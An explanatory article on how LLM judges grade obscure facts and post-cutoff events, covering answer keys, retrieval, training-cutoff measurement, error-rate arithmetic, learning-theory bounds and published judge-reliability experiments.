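# How AI graders handle obscure facts and events after their training cutoff

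## What an AI grader knows and how it can go wrong

An AI grader, or judge, is a large language model (LLM) that decides whether another model's answer or claim is correct. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and use it mainly to mark large test sets without paying people to read every answer. In the simplest set-up, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls pointwise scoring, the judge reads one question and the answer being judged, known as the candidate answer, and returns a score or a verdict. In pairwise comparison, it reads two candidate answers and picks the better one.

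Much of this work happens on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the tested model's score is usually the share of its answers that the judge marks correct. Fact-checking tools use judges in a similar way to assess claims from articles or chatbots. Developers also use judges in training, where the judge's approval acts as a reward that shapes a new model's behavior. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both evaluation and this kind of preference-based training as purposes of the method. Judges can be used on a large scale. For its report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) had a second Claude model grade the answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests, and had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behavior.

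Those two tests concern conduct, which a judge can assess from the text it is given. To grade an answer to a factual question, the judge also needs the correct answer, either from its training or from another source.

### Closed-book, with an answer key, with retrieved evidence

In closed-book judging, the model sees only the question and the candidate answer, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a version of this with two candidate answers as its baseline.

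With an answer key, the judge has a trusted correct answer and must decide whether the candidate answer agrees with it, which depends more on reading than on recall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a key particularly for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a judge with a key in *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark of dated news questions, and warn that it still occasionally gives high marks to plausible wrong answers. For example, the key gives March 21, 2025 as the date of the boxer George Foreman's death, but an answer stating that he was still alive in 2025 could score well.

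A judge that uses retrieved evidence receives documents or runs a search, then rules based on what it finds. It doesn't need to have learned the fact already, but it must still recognize that it needs to search, find a relevant and current page, and read it correctly. Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search can fail to notice that a question depends on its date or retrieve incomplete results.

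### Claims a judge may never have learned

Some facts concern long-tail entities, which are people, places, works or things that appear so rarely in the training data that the model learned little about them. The coach of NK Lokomotiva, a football club in Zagreb, is almost such an entity. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-2-7B-Chat answered Bilić when asked who coached the club in 2026. The correct answer was Jelavić, and Bilić matched no coach in the recorded history the paper used.

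An AI grader may also have missed specialist findings, even in a field it has learned a lot about. For example, the claim that a particular mutation halves an enzyme's activity may appear in only one journal article.

A judge can also go wrong on events after its training cutoff, the date after which little or nothing entered its training data. It has no information about new events. A gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, and a model whose data ended that summer could not have learned of it. When an event changes an existing fact, the judge may still have the old version. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. A judge with the same outdated information would mark "Shapiro" wrong and "Wolf" right.

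The categories can overlap. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for intervention. The model cited older, less protective American standards, although the European Union had made 15 micrograms per deciliter its limit in February 2024. The question was specialist and the model's answer was out of date, but the model expressed no uncertainty.

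Checking a model's confidence tends to miss facts that have changed since its training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues used 3,511 questions about who holds a post or owns something to test whether existing measures of uncertainty, consistency or correctness could identify the facts that had changed since each model's cutoff. Across six models, these methods scored 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations to detect change scored 0.80 to 0.93. The activations therefore contain some information about which facts are out of date, but the models' confidence does not reflect it. The models were fairly old, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and they were answering questions, not grading.

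Newer models have a related difficulty with changes that are in their training data. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests knowledge of the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map, and finds that most models that know of the reform still answer from the old map when the question does not mention the change. On questions about administrative units that the reform merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89 to 100% of the time when the prompt stated no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so less often, and even less often when the prompt gave a date after the reform. A closed-book judge seems likely to fall back on old facts in the same way, though the benchmark does not test grading.

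### The training cutoff is a blurred boundary

Developers usually publish a training cutoff as a single month, but a grader can't always check claims up to that month. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of why. Cheng and colleagues took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, measured which version each model predicted best, and called that version's date the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models matched versions from 2019 best, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The study traced such gaps to new web crawls, which contain many old pages, and to deduplication software, which misses copies that differ slightly.

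Their method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial developers seldom provide. LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers. Pęzik and colleagues drew candidate questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, and manually selected 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event was reported. Each model answers every question and is told to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. DeepSeek-V3 scores each answer from 0 to 2 using an answer key. A changepoint algorithm then takes the scores in order of event date and looks for dates when the average drops sharply. Those dates are the estimated cutoffs.

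The procedure put the drop for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Its average score fell from 0.72 before the drop to 0.19 after it, while its refusals rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still answered most questions about events it had not learned. Misreporting is common in other models too. For example, xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as 2023, about a year before the measured one.

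Many models' knowledge also declines gradually. On the public leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 1.50 for events of December 2024, 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February, 0.21 for March, 0.46 for April, 0.14 for May and zero for June. Anthropic's *Models overview* says the model's knowledge is reliable to May 2025 and its training data runs to August 2025. Judging by these scores, even the May date seems too late, but refusals also score zero, so some of the decline may come from trained caution rather than missing knowledge.

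Publishing both a reliable-knowledge date and a training-data date is more informative than publishing only one, but the two can be confused. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025. The overview lists August 2025 as the model's reliable-knowledge date and says its training data runs to January 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, the help page does give the training-data date.

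Where a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on American economic figures, stock prices and interest-rate decisions from specific dates. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on those from after mid-2021. LLMLagBench, however, finds that the same model's knowledge of news drops in February and September 2023, and Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested the small open OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts and found that some answers were current to the cutoff while others were years behind it.

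A judge's own statement that a claim is or is not within its knowledge is weak evidence. Llama-3.3-70B kept choosing the option "I know this value" for dates up to early 2023, well after its financial knowledge ended. GPT-5 made the opposite error. It answered 76% of the main set of questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full sample. On the facts it said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time, where guessing would have given about 27%.

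### Two errors, one refusal and a measure of agreement

A judge that must give a verdict on a claim it never learned has to guess. It can mark a correct claim as wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong claim as correct (a false acceptance). If the instructions allow it, the judge can instead abstain, which means declining to give a verdict because it cannot verify the claim. Coverage is the share of claims on which such a judge gives a verdict.

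The table shows ten claims, most adapted from examples in Elbadry and colleagues and LLMLagBench. The verdicts are invented examples of what a closed-book judge whose training data ends in late 2022 might give.

| Claim | Truth | Verdict if forced | Verdict if free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney headed the Bank of England in 2014 | true | accept | accept |
| Minella Times won the 2021 Grand National | true | accept | accept |
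| Mike Krzyzewski coached Duke's basketball team in early 2021 | true | accept | accept |
| Volodymyr Zelensky voiced Paddington Bear in Ukrainian | true | accept | accept |
| Luis Enrique coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | true | reject (false rejection) | reject (false rejection) |
| A gunman killed Brian Thompson in December 2024 | true | reject (false rejection) | abstain |
| Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | false | accept (false acceptance) | accept (false acceptance) |
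| Bilić coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | false | accept (false acceptance) | abstain |
| Toshiba owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020 | false | reject | abstain |
| Rosh Hashanah began in October in 2022 | false | reject | reject |

The judge gets six verdicts right and four wrong when it must rule on all ten claims. If allowed to abstain, it rules on seven and gets two of those wrong. Abstaining therefore avoids two errors but loses one correct verdict. The two remaining errors are on claims where its information is outdated, because nothing about those claims prompts it to abstain.

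Six right out of ten sounds better than it is, because some agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The forced verdicts accept six of the ten claims, and six of the ten are true, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The verdicts match the truth on six claims, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that accepted all ten claims without reading them would also be right on six, but its kappa would be 0. The LLMLagBench judge, which had an answer key, reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.83 against two human annotators on 500 questions.

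### How a correct total can hide wrong verdicts

Suppose the ten claims were one model's answers on a benchmark. Six are true, so the model's accuracy is 60%. The forced judge also accepts six, so the reported score is 60%. The score is correct even though four of the ten verdicts are wrong, because the two false acceptances cancel out the two false rejections.

Lee and colleagues give the general rule. Write θ for the true accuracy, a for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r for the share of right answers that it rejects. The expected score is then

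θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a

The first term counts the right answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers it accepts. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 10% of right ones (r). With these error rates, the score matches the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. Of 1,000 answers, 750 are then right and the judge rejects 75 of them, while 250 are wrong and it accepts 75 of those. The reported score is 75%, which is correct even though 150 verdicts are wrong. A model that is 50% accurate would score 60%, and one that is 90% accurate would score 84%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

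Running the same formula backwards recovers the true accuracy if someone has measured a and r by comparing the judge with human labels. Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labeled examples can narrow the uncertainty to under ten percentage points in one representative case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. The correction fixes only the overall accuracy estimate and cannot identify which verdicts were wrong. Readers of a fact-check need to know that, and it matters in training because each verdict rewards or penalizes a particular answer. The correction also depends on error rates that apply to the claims being judged, and rates measured on facts the judge learned well are a poor guide to its errors on events after its cutoff.

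## What theory says about judging facts one has not learned

A judge sorts claims into correct and incorrect, a kind of problem long studied in learning theory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses learning theory to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods. The paper is about models that write answers, but one step of its proof is about sorting correct claims from incorrect ones, and that step also applies to judges.

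### The valid-or-not problem

Kalai and colleagues imagine a classifier that reads a statement and labels it valid or an error. Half of its test statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors. For birthdays written as day and month, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier accepts a statement if that probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. A model that sorts badly in this way will also write errors:

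generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's own output and real text land above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can make δ large, so the bound does not imply that a finished chatbot must err, since it can decline to answer.

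Misclassification is high when facts follow no pattern. In the paper's model of arbitrary facts, the right answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. A language model can memorize the facts in its training text but can only guess at the rest.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how much is missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next such statement concerns somebody new is then about 20%, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced an earlier form of this bound. The facts the model gets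 wrong need not be the ones it saw once, since those are used only to estimate how much it never saw.

### What carries over to judges

The factor of two and the 20% figure are results about generators. What carries over is a step in the paper's appendix: on unseen facts without a pattern, a classifier errs half the time on average, however strict it is. Suppose a judge has never seen a person's birthday and would accept a share *a* of the 365 possible dates. Since the right date could equally be any of them, the judge accepts it with probability *a*, and it accepts a wrong date with the same probability. On a balanced test, its expected error rate is

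½(1 − a) + ½a = ½

A judge that accepts every date has the same total error as one that rejects every date, though the first makes only false acceptances and the second only false rejections. A larger model or longer reasoning does not change that total unless it adds information about the missing fact.

On a balanced test of true and false claims, a judge's error rate should be at least about half the share of unseen facts given by Turing's estimate. If a fifth of birthday questions concern unseen facts, the judge should err on at least about a tenth of the test. This assumes that the claims come from the same mix as the training text, which is false for events after the cutoff. Nearly every fact about those events is unseen, no matter how few facts appeared only once in training.

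Real rare facts also tend to come with partial clues. The coach of NK Lokomotiva, a football club in Zagreb, probably has a Croatian name, and an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, contains digits that identify the publisher. Such clues let a judge do better than chance against random errors, but a wrong answer from another language model is seldom random, since that model probably used the same clues. If it names "Bilić" as the coach when the answer is "Jelavić", the judge can't detect the error from the name alone, because both are plausible.

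### Facts the judge saw but stored poorly

Rarity does not explain every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get country capitals wrong, as one would expect from the bound. But models often invent references to publications, even though real titles usually appear in several places. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store such titles.

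Limited memory is one possible reason a model can be as confident in some false claims as in true ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat fact-judging as a membership test, in which the model gives its confidence that a claim is on the list of facts it learned. They assume that true facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims and that the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Even so, the most memory-efficient strategy gives the same high confidence to every fact on the list and to some false claims. With B bits of memory per fact, this happens to 1/2^B of false claims, or one in eight with three bits. A stricter confidence threshold cannot reject these claims without also rejecting every fact on the list.

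Guo and Li tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs. The false ISBNs had the same publisher patterns as the real ones. In both cases, the models' confidence scores came within 14 to 22% of the theoretical optimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not measurably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

But in their set-up, everything not on the list counts as false. A judge that followed this rule would reject every true claim it had not learned, including all news from after its cutoff.

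Training on more true statements may not help a judge spot false ones either. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models a detector that reads a stream of true statements and must eventually decide whether a given language model produces any false ones. This is impossible in most cases, because if the detector accepts too many statements as true, no true statement will reveal the mistake. Detection becomes possible in every case the paper considers if the detector also sees statements labeled as false, but this result assumes that it has unlimited time and eventually sees every statement with its label. A real judge sees only some statements, so labeled errors can teach it what false claims tend to look like, but not a fact that follows no pattern and is missing from its training.

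### When only plausibility is left

A judge that lacks the fact can still assess whether a claim looks plausible. In an invented example, 70 of 100 claims are true, and the judge accepts every claim that looks plausible to it, which includes 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones.

The grader accepts 56 of the 70 true claims and 18 of the 30 false ones, so it judges 68 of the 100 claims correctly. It would have judged 70 correctly by accepting every claim. Of the 26 claims it rejects, 14 are true, so more than half of its rejections are wrong.

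The judge's sense of plausibility carries some information, with a kappa of about 0.21. False claims look implausible twice as often as true ones (40% against 20%), but true claims outnumber false ones by 7 to 3, so the odds are still 7 to 6 that a claim that looks implausible is true. At these rates, the judge beats both accepting every claim and rejecting every claim only if between 43% and 67% of claims are true. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would make the judge look useful, because it would get 60 verdicts out of 100 right instead of 50.

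Making the judge stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows more invented settings for the same 100 claims.

| Setting | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False rejections | False acceptances | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 7 | 24 | 69 |
| Original | 80% | 60% | 14 | 18 | 68 |
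| Strict | 50% | 30% | 35 | 9 | 56 |
| Very strict | 20% | 10% | 56 | 3 | 41 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Moving from the original setting to the strict one prevents nine false acceptances but causes 21 more false rejections. If a false acceptance did three times as much harm as a false rejection, the strict setting would be the best of the six.

### Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

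The judge could also abstain on the doubtful claims, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way.

Their 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

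Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses L points, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

They tested this on four leading models with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under plain accuracy, the method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When each error lost a point, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28, even though the question didn't state the penalty. When the questions stated the scoring, the method helped all four models at every penalty tested. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

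The same arithmetic applies to a judge whose developers score it by its agreement with human labels. In the invented example, a claim that looks plausible to the judge has a 76% chance of being true, and one that looks implausible has a 54% chance. If only agreement counts, the judge should accept all 100 claims. With a penalty of 3, it should accept the 74 plausible ones and abstain on the rest, and with a penalty of 9 it should abstain on everything.

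### Why an outdated belief is worse than none

The judge that still treats Wolf, not Shapiro, as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 gets every verdict wrong if half the answers it grades name Wolf and half name Shapiro. A judge with no information would get half right on average.

The damage depends on what the wrong answers are. If they named random politicians, the outdated judge would correctly reject them and be right half the time, like the uninformed judge. But models trained on similar text are likely to have learned the same old facts, so the outdated judge may often accept the wrong answers it sees.

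Systematic errors also do more harm than random ones when the aim is to rank models. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked ten leading models almost correctly. Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, was right 79% of the time but got the ranking badly wrong.

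A judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose it grades true-or-false answers against its own and is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets those 80 right and ten more, while model B gets all 100 right. The judge gives model A 90 points, because A shares ten of its mistakes, and gives model B only 80. A newer model could lose points in this way on every question where its knowledge is more up to date than the judge's.

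Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose verdicts match the truth 90% of the time overall can still make a model's score wrong by ten points in either direction. Unless evaluators know more about the judge's errors, they would need agreement above 99% to be sure of correctly ranking two models that are two points apart.

### A weak judge saves at most half the labels

Besides the correction based on error rates, evaluators can use prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large set of answers, and people supply true labels for a small sample that the judge has also graded. The evaluators calculate the judge's average grade minus the true average on that sample, then subtract this difference from the judge's average on the large set. The resulting estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

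Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many true labels a judge can save. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Under these conditions, ρ² cannot exceed one half. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and 900 of the judge's verdicts are correct. The judge might catch all 100 wrong answers but also reject 100 right ones. Half of its rejections would then be mistaken, so a rejection would be weak evidence of an error. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so matching the precision of 1,000 labels without the judge would still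 take at least about 556 labels with it.

The actual savings were often smaller. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but the factor stayed below two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

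The limit of two does not hold when judging is easier than answering, as it may be for a judge with an answer key. If the judge makes half as many errors as the tested model, the limit rises to four. The proof also assumes that evaluators pick answers to label at random and know nothing in advance about the judge's error rates. Labeling each subject separately might save more, but when Claude judged GPT-4 on MMLU's 57 subjects, the savings factor exceeded two in only six.

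Later work looks for better ways to use the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with corrections based on the judge's error rates, and identifies conditions under which prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers, which could suit a judge that is reliable on well-known facts and poor on recent events.

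## Experiments with specialist questions and rare entities

If a judge model without an answer key relies on facts learned in training, it should grade well on questions it can answer correctly and badly on the others. Researchers can check this by having a model answer a set of questions and then grade other models' answers to the same questions.

### Grading questions the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test mainly on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the model must work out the effect on her accounts for the first nine months. The cost for that period is $7,875, of which she still owes $4,875.

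The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the answer keys, and the researchers first corrected the 15 that contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions. The researchers collected three expert verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers and set aside the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded the answers with no answer key, with its own answer as the key, and with an expert's answer as the key. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

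| GPT-4o's task | Its own answer to the question | No key | Own answer as key | Expert's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct answer of two | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct answer of two | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade a single answer | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade a single answer | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own answer as the key, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. With an expert's key, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.83, so most of the gap came from not having the right answer rather than from those questions being harder to grade.

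The other judges showed the same pattern. When Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, compared two answers to questions it had failed, its kappa was −0.08 without a key, slightly worse than chance, and 0.75 with an expert's key. Krumdick and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with GPT-4o on the same answers and found that a small judge with a key could grade better than a large one without.

GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so nearly a third of them fell into the group it graded badly. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 46% correctly. Without an answer key, an evaluator has no direct way to tell which questions a model gets wrong.

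Experts could check a model's answers instead of writing much of the answer key from scratch. On questions that experts confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 when given expert-written keys, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers as keys, and 0.46 with no key. However, the judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no key or used their own answer as one. An expert's key reduced this bias.

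The latest version of the paper is from April 2026, but all five judges are models from 2024. Current models would answer many more of these questions correctly and would probably grade more of them well. The results are therefore more useful for showing that a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question than for estimating how often current judges make mistakes.

### How far answering limits grading

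Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) express this dependence as a formula in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They assume that a judge without an answer key works out its own answer and accepts the candidate answer if the two match. If the judge's own answer is right with probability c, it accepts a right candidate answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. With k possible answers and the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, this happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

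Chen and colleagues measure the judge by the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. Under their assumptions, this chance is

½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

A judge that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly should score about 0.73. The same judge should score 0.80 if the answers are free text, because two independent mistakes almost never match. If a judge is only guessing among the options, its score falls to 0.5.

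The formula gives an upper limit because models often make the same mistakes. A judge that could answer 60% of the questions would score only 0.60 if its own answer matched 40% of the wrong answers it graded, regardless of the number of options.

To test the upper limit of AI grading, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet grade answers by Claude Haiku, a smaller model. The questions covered research mathematics, general facts and graduate-level science. The science questions came from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark.

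| Questions | Sonnet's own accuracy | Predicted ceiling | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (five options) | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| General facts (free text) | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science (four options) | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The scores for mathematics and general facts compare right and wrong answers to the same question. If they compared answers across questions, a judge could score above 0.5 just by recognizing hard questions and giving all answers to them low marks. On the factual questions, comparing answers only within each question lowered Sonnet's score from 0.86 to 0.74. Pooling questions may therefore make a judge look better at detecting errors than it is.

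Haiku scored 0.79 as a judge on graduate science questions, above the formula's maximum of 0.69. The researchers had only one answer to grade per question, so they could not remove the effect of difficulty. Haiku may also have solved some questions with help from the reasoning in the answers it was grading.

Four open models gave similar results on mathematics, answering 8 to 21% of the questions correctly and scoring between 0.31 and 0.57 as judges. On graduate science, three small models answered 26 to 42% of the questions correctly, somewhat better than guessing, but still graded at about chance level.

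A published benchmark score can overstate what a judge knows. Sonnet got 84% on GPQA-Diamond when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished answering, but 63% when they counted all the questions. On similar questions that had circulated less online, it got 55%.

Judges can still grade some specialist questions well. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested judges on structured physics exam questions. Without the official solution, Gemini ranked the students' answers much as human markers did, with a correlation of 0.845. The judges' marks were typically off by 4 to 12% of the available marks, whether or not they had the correct solution. A judge can work out the answer to such a question from general principles, which it can't do for a laboratory measurement reported in one paper.

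### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested judges on measurements of this kind in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials in place of silicon. Each answer is a value from a single paper, the best result among certain cells, a count of papers, a median, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years.

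Six systems answered every question, all using the open model Qwen3-14B to write the answers. One answered from memory, and four searched the text of the papers in different ways. The sixth searched the text and could also query the database in SQL, a standard database language. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct under fixed rules. For example, the rules allowed a median to be off by 5%.

Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B then graded all the answers three times, first with the computed key and the scoring rule, then with the passages the system had retrieved and any database queries and results, and finally with only the question and the answer.

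| Judge | Information | Kappa | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | key | 0.982 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | passages | 0.576 | 33.2% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | neither | 0.557 | 30.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | key | 0.673 | 16.6% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | passages | 0.226 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
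| Qwen3-14B | neither | 0.087 | 41.1% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | key | 0.621 | 7.3% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | passages | 0.248 | 44.5% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | neither | 0.112 | 22.4% | 58.0% | 62.1% |

With the answer key, Opus made almost no mistakes. With neither the key nor the passages, it rejected 30.7% of the right answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common as right ones, it still accepted about 400 wrong answers while rejecting about 280 right ones. Nearly four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong.

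Opus's unaided verdicts were correct 84.9% of the time, only about five points better than rejecting every answer. The two Qwen models were correct 55.2% and 49.2% of the time, far below that baseline. Averaging over repeated runs would probably not help much, because regrading 300 answers without a key gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time.

### Why the retrieved passages did not help

Giving Opus the passages raised its kappa from 0.557 to 0.576, which is within the margin of error. A system retrieved at most eight passages per question, about 2,400 words in all, while a median or a trend can depend on hundreds of papers. Even relevant, accurate passages could therefore contain too little to check the answer. On comparisons and trends, Opus's kappas were 0.09 or lower without the key, little better than chance, and 0.90 and 0.92 with it.

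More surprisingly, Opus also accepted many wrong answers to questions about values from a single paper, 35.0% without passages and 30.0% with them. Han and colleagues point out that a paper usually reports many cells, including controls and early versions as well as the best one. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5%, a passage may show that the paper reports that figure but not which cell it belongs to.

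The passages did help the smaller judges, whose kappas roughly doubled but remained low. The change came partly from Qwen3-8B becoming stricter. It accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44.5% of right answers, up from 22.4%.

Background text helps much more when it contains the fact in question. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark of right and invented answers. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) was 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the answer key. The key has an advantage partly because a right answer to a short question tends to repeat it, so the judge can match the wording.

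### Plausible database answers and a reversed ranking

Without an answer key, Opus was most easily misled by the system that could query the database. It accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11% for the systems that only searched text. The system was the most accurate of the six, with 52.6% of its answers correct, but Opus estimated its accuracy at 66.4%.

Seeing the queries and their results helped Opus find some of the errors, such as when the system calculated a mean instead of a median or confused lead-free tin cells with tin–lead alloy cells. But Opus still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, and only giving it the answer key reduced this to 0.8%. When it could see the queries, it also rejected 24.2% of the right answers. These mistakes nearly canceled out, so its grades gave the system an accuracy of 52.2%, almost exactly the true figure.

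Many evaluators care less about exact scores than about which system is best. Han and colleagues measured how well the judge ranked the systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge's order matches the true order and −1 if it is the reverse. Opus scored 1.00 with the key, 0.87 with passages and 0.73 with neither. The large gap between the best system and the worst made part of this ranking easy.

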